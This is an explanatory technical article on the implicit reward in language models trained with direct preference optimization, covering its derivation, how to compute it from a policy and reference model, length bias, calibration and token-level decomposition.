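# Implicit reward models in language models trained with direct preference optimization

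## Preference training and where the implicit reward comes from

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, with a label for the better one. Training raises the probability of the better answers relative to the worse ones, with changes measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the method in May 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They presented it as a simpler replacement for a procedure that first trained a separate model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that scored higher.

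The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to a by-product of training called the implicit reward. Anyone with both the trained model and the frozen copy can compute it for any answer by dividing the answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the frozen copy, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant. Under certain assumptions, the implicit reward ranks answers to a prompt exactly as the omitted scoring model would have.

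DPO was slow to catch on. In *Lecture 6* of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert recalls that it took people until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made it work. The openly released chat models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a wave of research on DPO. Lambert now describes it as one of several interchangeable optimizers in training that runs over many rounds of feedback.

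### Policies and their probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. Because these products are so small, practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of the same answer is about −69.

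A language model can be viewed as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here each action is an entire answer, and the model assigns a probability to every answer to a prompt.

Preference training comes after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining on a large body of text teaches the policy to predict the next token, and supervised fine-tuning on good example answers teaches it to follow instructions. The fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed during preference training.

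### From comparisons to a reward

Example answers take a lot of work to write, and open questions have no single right answer. Comparisons are easier to collect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can often tell which of two answers is safer or more accurate. Each such judgment yields a preference pair, consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used, from the AI company Anthropic, has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in such a pair.

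A list of comparisons is not yet a quantity that training can maximize. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

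Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When two answers have equal rewards, raters split evenly between them. With a reward gap of 1, 73% prefer the answer with the higher reward, and with a gap of 3, 95% do. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The derivation of DPO depends on this invariance. Zhao also concludes from it that the zero point of a reward learned from comparisons is arbitrary, so a raw score cannot show whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

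An explicit reward model is a network that estimates $r^*$. Developers commonly take the fine-tuned language model and add an output layer that produces a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. They then fit those parameters by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the preference pairs. The loss is small when the chosen answers score well above the rejected ones. In statistical terms this is logistic regression on differences of reward.

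### The two-stage method

Fitting the reward model is the first stage of what the field calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the second stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. A penalty holds it near the reference model. The goal is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

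The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it for a prompt, draw answers from the policy, take the log of the policy's probability for each answer divided by the reference model's probability for it, and average:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

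The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to its training data, and a policy far from the reference model produces answers unlike that data. Without a penalty, the policy can also collapse to a single high-scoring answer for each prompt.

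In a toy example of this trade-off, a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. A policy identical to the reference model gets an average reward of 0.90 with no penalty. A policy that always answers A gets a reward of 2, but its divergence penalty of 1.61 reduces the total to 0.39. The best possible policy mixes the answers and scores 1.14 after the penalty.

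Nobody can find the best mixture for a real language model by inspection. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the objective is not differentiable in the ordinary way, and developers use reinforcement learning instead, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO). This is computationally heavy. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once for the two-stage method and two for DPO.

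### Solving for the reward

DPO starts from the same objective but solves it on paper. For a single prompt and any reward function $r$, the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$ brings everything under one logarithm:

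$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The denominator is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The one defect is that these products do not sum to 1 over all answers, so they do not form a probability distribution. Their sum, the partition function, supplies the correction:

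$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Dividing the products by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*$, and the quantity to minimize becomes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

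In the toy case the three products are 1.48, 1.36 and 0.30, and $Z$ is 3.14. The best policy therefore gives A a probability of 0.47, B 0.43 and C 0.10. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 would raise A's probability to 0.73, while a very large $\beta$ would keep the policy close to the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work. What had kept it from direct use is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens. Their contribution was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

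$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

The term with the two policies is the implicit reward. What remains, $\beta\log Z(x)$, is still impossible to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. The toy case, with $\beta=1$ and $\log Z = 1.14$, looks like this:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy's probability | Implicit reward |
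|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.14 |

Every implicit reward is 1.14 lower than the reward it came from. B has a positive reward and a negative implicit reward, because the best policy gives it slightly less probability than the reference model did. The gaps between answers, however, are the same in both columns, and the Bradley–Terry model uses nothing but gaps. Two answers to the same prompt share the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it drops out on subtraction:

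$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

The chance that a rater prefers one answer now depends on two language models and no reward model. The best policy $\pi^*$ is still unknown, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

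$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward-model loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The derivation treats the whole answer as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) later derived the same loss by treating each token as a separate action.

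At the start of training, the policy usually equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. Each training step then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight starts at 0.5, and it is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favors the rejected answer and about 0.05 when the margin is 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, training could cause the model to repeat the same word over and over.

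### What the 2023 paper claimed

Rafailov and colleagues prove a precise version of the claim in their subtitle. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences under Bradley–Terry and have the same best policy under the KL penalty. The paper's central theorem is that, if $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability, each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1. Replacing an explicit reward with an implicit one therefore loses no generality, at least if $\pi$ can be any distribution.

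The same algebra also works in the other direction, where it requires much weaker assumptions. For any policy and reference model that both give every answer some probability, however they were trained, the scaled log ratio of their probabilities is a reward function, and the policy is optimal for that reward under the KL penalty. This optimality follows from the definition, so it is not evidence that training instilled the reward. The theorem alone also does not show that the score matches what raters wanted.

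The paper's experiments tested policies of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 acting as judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a direct comparison, human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. When the same policies summarized news articles, which were absent from their preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. These experiments evaluated the text that the policies wrote, but did not measure how well the implicit reward ranks answers written by other models or people. The paper also leaves for further study how well DPO generalizes beyond the training distribution compared with an explicit reward model.

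### What the derivation needs

The step from rewards to preferences assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out ties and cycles, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes in its list of DPO's assumptions. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, no assignment of rewards fits, because the three reward gaps would each have to be 0.85 and yet sum to zero. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course lists problems with modelling real preferences: drift during labelling, dependence on framing, intransitivity in complex cases, and the reduction of many dimensions to one number. Two-stage training with a Bradley–Terry reward model has the same weakness. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, identifies two approximations in RLHF. The first replaces pairwise preferences with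 rewards for single answers, and the second trusts a reward model on answers outside its data. According to the paper, DPO avoids only the second.

The closed-form solution assumes a policy class that can express any distribution over answers. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) call such a class tabular, as if the model stored a separate entry for every prompt and answer. Actual networks have far fewer parameters than such a table would have entries, so there may be no parameter setting that expresses the reward behind the preferences.

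The remaining requirement is that training reaches the minimum of the loss, on enough data to determine the preference probabilities. Preference datasets often hold a single label per pair. For a pair labelled once, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no finite minimum, so the size of the implicit reward depends partly on when training stops. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Fisch and colleagues in which implicit rewards drifted towards infinite magnitude. The loss also applies only to answers that appear in some pair. For all others, the implicit reward depends on how the network generalizes, which the derivation does not cover.

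Yang and colleagues argue for a further condition, that the best policy must make the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one. This condition fails in the toy case when $\beta$ is raised to 2. The best policy gives A, the answer with the higher reward, a probability of 0.33 and B 0.49, because the reference model favoured B too strongly for the reward gap to overcome. They conclude that DPO and RLHF then have different objectives, which seems too strong. The substitution behind the DPO loss holds whichever answer is more probable, and with unlimited Bradley–Terry data and an unrestricted policy class both methods have the same optimum, with B still more probable than A. Their argument is stronger for ordinary training runs. The weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows, so if the chosen answer starts out much less probable than the rejected one, learning can slow before it becomes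 the more probable answer, even though the margin already looks large.

None of these conditions holds exactly for a real language model, but the implicit reward can still be computed for any such model. It is unclear how to interpret the score, because its zero point is arbitrary and its value depends on $\beta$ and the reference model. The algebra also does not show how accurately the score ranks answers, especially unfamiliar ones, compared with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. Finally, a policy can be optimal for a reward by definition without pursuing it in any richer sense, so separate evidence is needed to establish whether the implicit reward describes something the policy pursues.

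## Computing the score from two models

Computing the implicit reward of an existing answer takes one pass through each model and some arithmetic. It requires no training, and neither model has to generate text.

1. Obtain the weights of the policy and the reference model. A chat service that returns only its own text is not enough, because the calculation needs the probability of a given answer, whoever wrote it.
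2. Put the prompt and answer into the chat template from training, which is the fixed pattern of markers around each turn of a conversation. Split the result into tokens with the same tokenizer for both models.
3. Run the policy once on the whole text. At each position in the answer, look up the log-probability of the token that actually comes next, and add up these numbers. Leave out the prompt's tokens.
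4. Repeat step 3 with the reference model.
5. Subtract the reference model's total from the policy's total and multiply by $\beta$.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the two models give a preference pair these log-probabilities:

| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −52 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Rejected | −60 | −70 | −10 | −1.0 |

The margin is 0.8, which the logistic function converts to an implied preference of 69% for the chosen answer. Both rewards are negative because training made both answers less probable. The chosen answer scores higher only because its probability fell by a factor of about 7, while the rejected answer's fell by a factor of about 22,000.

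The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short program that computes the DPO loss and the reward accuracy from the same four log-probabilities per pair. The program counts a tie as a failure, whereas *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts it as half a success. Before the first training step, the policy and reference model are identical, so every pair is a tie and accuracy is 0% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

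Errors in the template or tokens matter because the score is often a small difference between large numbers. In preference data that Yang and colleagues analyzed, the reference model's log-probability gap between chosen and rejected answers had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward required an average change of only 0.20 in that gap. Individual pairs may need much larger changes, but a formatting mistake that shifts a gap of 47 by 1% changes it by 0.47, more than twice that average.

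### Prompts, β and the reference model

The implicit reward omits $\beta\log Z(x)$, the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, so it can compare only answers to the same prompt. Suppose an answer to a cooking question scores 0.5 and an answer to a legal question scores 2. If the missing terms are 3 and 0.2, the underlying rewards are 3.5 and 2.2, and the order reverses. Averaging over many answers does not help. The mean score of the policy's own answers to a prompt is, by definition,

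$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

A high average therefore means that the policy has moved far from the reference model on that prompt, whether or not its answers improved.

Within one prompt, the score can rank any number of answers. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. In this model, an answer's chance of coming first is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the answers' scores. In the earlier toy example with answers A, B and C, the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give chances of 67%, 24% and 9%. The implicit rewards give the same chances because the prompt-only term again cancels.

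Once both models are fixed, $\beta$ sets only the scale of the score. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, omits $\beta$ and compares the log ratios directly, since any positive $\beta$ gives the same order. But $\beta$ does change the implied preference. With the log-probabilities in the table, it would be 52% for a $\beta$ of 0.01 and 98% for a $\beta$ of 0.5. Only the value of $\beta$ used in training gives the probability that the loss fitted to the labels. That value also influenced what the policy learned, so retraining with a different $\beta$ can change the order of answers.

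Replacing the reference model has a larger effect. If $\pi'_{\text{ref}}$ takes the place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the new score $\hat r'_\theta$ differs from the old one by $\beta$ times the log ratio of the two references:

$$\hat r'_\theta(x,y) - \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi'_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This change varies from answer to answer, so it does not cancel in the margin. If a second reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −49 and the rejected one −72, the rewards become −0.3 and 0.2. The margin is then −0.5 and the implied preference 38%, so the ranking reverses even though the policy is the same.

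*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the margin, before multiplication by $\beta$, as the policy's log-probability gap between the two answers minus the reference model's gap. In the first table, these gaps are 18 and 10. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference model's gap as a constant offset for each pair, since training never changes it.

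### Which checkpoint to use as the reference

The natural choice of reference model is the frozen model from DPO training, usually the checkpoint from which training started. The DPO loss fitted the log ratio between the trained model and this reference, so using any other reference adds a term to the score that the preference labels never influenced.

The reference model's checkpoint is not always available. Lambert and colleagues evaluated DPO models only where they had access to the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues had preference data but not the model that wrote the answers, they fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers and used it as the reference during DPO. A substitute made after training would be less sound, because the log ratios would compare the policy with a model it was never trained against.

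When a model is trained in several rounds, the score can be computed against the latest round's reference or against the original model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, start each round from the previous round's policy and also use that policy as the new reference. To label fresh answers, they score them with the latest policy against the reference used to train it, which isolates what the latest round added. The original model is the better reference for measuring the combined effect of all rounds, because the log ratios of successive rounds add up to the log ratio between the last policy and the original model. With a constant $\beta$, the rewards add up too.

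*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that using a stronger reference model in training improved the policy only if the two models were compatible, probably through similar architectures or pretraining data. They did not need to share a tokenizer, since each model can split the same answer in its own way and still give it a total log-probability. Step 2 can therefore be relaxed when scoring a whole answer, but a token-by-token score needs matching tokens. These results do not support switching to a stronger reference after training, because the score would then include differences between the original and new references.

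### Sums, averages and the end of the answer

The derivation of DPO uses the sum of the token log-probabilities, but some methods divide this sum by the answer's length. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, train one version of their method on each answer's log ratio against a reference model, divided by the answer's number of tokens.

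The summed and averaged scores can disagree. If the chosen answer in the first table has 20 tokens and the rejected one 200, their log ratios of −2 and −10 become −0.10 and −0.05 per token, so the rejected answer scores higher. The sum is the right score for an ordinary DPO model, because training fitted the sum and the policy is optimal for that reward under the KL penalty. Averaging makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but it loses this connection to the policy unless training also used the average.

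The token that ends an answer belongs in the sum. Without it, the calculation gives the probability that an answer begins with the given text, but the implicit reward concerns the complete answer. If the reference model gives the end token a probability of 0.9 and the policy gives it 0.3, including the token lowers the reward by 0.11 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Khorasani and colleagues count this token in an answer's length whenever they score it. Answers cut off at a length limit are an exception because the model never produced an end token.

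### Scores without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model altogether. Their score is the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's by a target amount $\gamma$. Good results came from a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. This $\beta$ multiplies an average per token, so its size is not comparable with a DPO value such as 0.1.

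Meng and colleagues argue that the score used in training should resemble the quantity that guides generation, which depends only on the policy's own probabilities. Their method cut training time by roughly 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. It beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of chat answers.

These gains don't justify dropping the reference model when scoring with a DPO policy. The summed log-probability of an answer, times $\beta$, equals its implicit reward plus $\beta$ times the reference model's log-probability. In the first table this gives −5.2 and −7.0, which raises the margin from 0.8 to 1.8. The extra 1.0 comes entirely from a gap that existed before preference training. Averaging the log-probabilities over 20 and 200 tokens gives −2.6 and −0.35 per token, which puts the rejected answer far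 ahead only because its words are more predictable. In *RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark for reward models, leaving out the reference model lowered the accuracy of DPO models. This is consistent with SimPO's success because SimPO fits the reference-free score to the preference labels, while DPO fits the log ratio. It is safest to score a policy with the formula from its own training loss.

### How length bias enters and how to test for it

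Because the score is a sum over tokens, small but consistent differences add up. If the policy gives each token of a typical answer a log-probability 0.01 higher than the reference model does, an answer of 1,000 tokens gains 10, or 1.0 in reward at a $\beta$ of 0.1. That exceeds the whole margin in the first table. Preference data can create such a difference, because raters tend to favor longer answers. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes some of the effect of length, since both models' total log-probabilities usually fall as an answer grows, but not the part the policy learned from the labels.

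Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested for length bias by regressing the implicit reward on answer length. Chosen answers were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in their dialogue dataset and 8% longer in their summary dataset, but policies trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Length explained little or none of the variation in the implicit reward on the datasets' answers, but 30–46% of it on answers the policies wrote.

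Park and colleagues attribute this contrast to a reward that becomes inaccurate outside its training data. But part of the contrast may come from how the score is computed. When the policy writes an answer, the expected log ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Longer samples therefore tend to get higher scores even if training instilled no preference for length. Scores for answers from another source have no such built-in tendency to rise with length. A fairer test would score answers from a third model and compare only answers to the same prompt, which also cancels the unknown term that depends only on the prompt.

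Another check is to measure the length of the answers the score prefers. Chen and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt from the policy and labeled the ones with the highest and lowest implicit rewards as chosen and rejected. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer, while the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, showed almost no difference in length. They then subtracted a penalty proportional to length, tuned to bring the average difference close to zero, which left the chosen answers 21 characters shorter on average. Further training on the corrected pairs, mixed with some of the original data, raised two models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.0 and 9.4 percentage points, so the corrected score carried useful information. But the tuning assumes that better answers are not longer on average than worse ones, which may be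 false for questions that need detail.

Both checks can make a real link between length and quality look like bias. Pairs with trusted labels help to tell the two apart. Meng and colleagues plotted the margin against the length difference between chosen and rejected answers. For a SimPO variant trained on summed log-probabilities, the margin was negative when the chosen answer was shorter, so the score was higher for the longer, rejected answer. The same comparison can be made for any implicit reward. If reward accuracy is high when the chosen answer is longer and below 50% when it is shorter, the score relies too much on length.

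### The scale and uncertainty of the margin

The 69% preference implied in the worked pair can be tested against labels. Across many pairs with that prediction, raters should prefer the favored answer about 69% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a simple check, which sorts predictions into ten bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed share of preferences. This check doesn't work on the usual data format, which always lists the chosen answer first and so makes every observed share 100%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this problem by adding a copy of each pair with the answers swapped and the label reversed. It also tests whether upper and lower bounds on the preference probability are accurate, but the implicit reward of a single policy doesn't come with such bounds.

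Even a well-calibrated probability does not reveal how much better one answer is. Khorasani and colleagues start from a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the noise in people's judgments varies between prompts:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)}{q^*(x)}\right).$$

A larger $q^*(x)$ means noisier judgments. A reward gap of 0.8 with a noise scale of 1 gives a preference of 69%, and so does a gap of 1.6 with a noise scale of 2. Preference labels alone cannot distinguish these cases. The same margin of 0.8 may therefore reflect different gaps in quality on a vague prompt and a precise one.

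The method uses ratings, from 1 to 3, of how strongly people preferred the chosen answer. It first trains five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and computes each policy's margins on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns a scale for each prompt, between 0.5 and 2, by comparing those margins with the strength ratings. The final policy trains with this scale fixed. Its loss subtracts a target that grows with the strength rating from the margin, then divides the result by the scale.

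The network has to pool information across prompts because most prompts provide too little on their own. In the training data from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset with strength ratings, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts have only one distinct pair of answers. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the learned scale may reflect errors in the auxiliary policies as well as uncertainty among raters. Answer length can also distort the scale. They construct a case in which two prompts have identical margins per token, but the answers to one vary more in length. Fitting to summed scores gives that prompt a larger scale, and dividing by length removes the difference.

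An automatic judge preferred the resulting 8-billion-parameter model with length normalization to an ordinary DPO model on 68% and 65% of prompts in two HelpSteer3 test sets. When the scale was fixed at 1 for every prompt, these rates were 62% and 57%. The learned scale thus seems to help training, although the main comparisons used one random seed. The judge compared the text that the models wrote, so the results do not show that the rescaled margins predict human preferences more accurately.

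*TUR-DPO* (2026) handles uncertainty by weighting each pair separately and by adding a term to the margin, built from signals about an answer's meaning, structure and uncertainty. Training fits the sum of the log-ratio margin and this added term to the labels, so the log ratio alone gives only part of the learned preference. To recover the full preference from the finished model, the calculation has to include the added term. The same is true of a DPO variant by Park and colleagues that adds a multiple of each answer's length to its implicit reward in the loss.

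## Splitting the score across tokens and reasoning steps

The implicit reward is a single number for a whole answer, but it can be split to show which parts of the answer made it high or low. Each model's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the implicit reward is one too. If the answer $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, then

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

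With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a token whose probability is 0.2 under the reference model and 0.4 under the policy adds 0.07 to the score. A token whose probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02 subtracts 0.23. These terms add up exactly to the score, but their individual meanings are less obvious because the DPO loss depends only on the total.

### Each term as an advantage

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues interpret the terms by treating an answer as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Each token receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, which can be zero, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the answer's total reward. The policy is still subject to the KL penalty for departing from the reference model.

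Three quantities from reinforcement learning describe the prospects of an unfinished answer:

- The value $V^*(s)$ is the reward, minus the KL penalty, that the best policy expects to collect from state $s$ onwards. It is zero once the answer has ended.
- The Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward for writing token $a$ in state $s$ plus the value of the resulting text.
- The advantage $A^*(s,a)$ is $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. It measures how much better or worse token $a$ is than what the best policy expected in state $s$.

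The definition of the Q-function is a form of the Bellman equation, which links the value of one state to the value of the next:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Choosing the next token is now the same problem as choosing a whole answer, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward. It therefore has the same kind of solution:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

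Taking logarithms and substituting the Bellman equation gives the meaning of each term:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = A^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

A token's score is its reward plus the change it makes to the value. When the scores of a whole answer are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value at the prompt. The value at the prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the original derivation.

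This notation follows *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the KL penalty separate from the Q-function. Rafailov and colleagues include the reference model's log-probability in $Q^*$. In their version, every language model's logits (the raw numbers from which it computes token probabilities) are a Q-function for some reward. As with whole answers, the equations alone therefore do not show that the scores match what raters wanted.

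### A three-token example

Suppose the prompt is "Who wrote *Emma*?" and each word is one token. The reference model begins with "Jane" or "George", each with probability 0.5. After "Jane" it writes "Austen" with probability 0.6 and "Eyre" with probability 0.4, and after "George" it always writes "Eliot". An end token then completes the answer. The correct answer has a total reward of 2, each wrong answer has a total reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1.

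If the reward arrives only with the end token, the value is 1.07 at the prompt, 1.58 after "Jane" and 2 after "Jane Austen". Neither name receives a reward directly, so each one's score is the amount by which it raises the value, which is 0.51 for "Jane" and 0.42 for "Austen". The end token scores zero because the outcome is already certain by then, and its reward of 2 is offset by the drop in value from 2 to 0.

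The same scores result from other ways of distributing the reward:

| Token | Reward at the end | Reward on "Austen" | Reward on both names | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jane" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.51 |
| "Austen" | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 |
| End token | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.93 |

When both names earn a reward, "Eyre" must earn −1 so that "Jane Eyre" still totals zero. The three reward functions differ by potential-based shaping, which adds the change in some function $\Phi$ of the text so far:

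$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero after the end token, the rewards added by shaping sum to $-\Phi$ at the prompt over a whole answer. This sum is the same for every answer to that prompt, so the preferences do not change. Shaping also lowers the value of each state by $\Phi$, which exactly offsets the added reward in the token score. The best policy and its token scores therefore stay the same, and we cannot determine which tokens earned the reward from comparisons between complete answers, however many we collect. This also limits what we can infer about a policy's goals from its token scores.

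The log ratio is the member of this family of rewards for which $\Phi$ equals $V^*$. With this choice, every state has a value of zero, so the best policy can be computed one token at a time without looking ahead. This is convenient for generating text, but it does not make the log ratio a better record of where the reward was earned.

Token scores also depend on the probabilities the reference model assigns to each token. If the reference model always wrote "Austen" after "Jane", then "Jane" would get a score of 0.57 and "Austen" would get zero, even with the same rewards. A high score often marks the point where an answer became likely to succeed, which may come well before the words a rater would praise.

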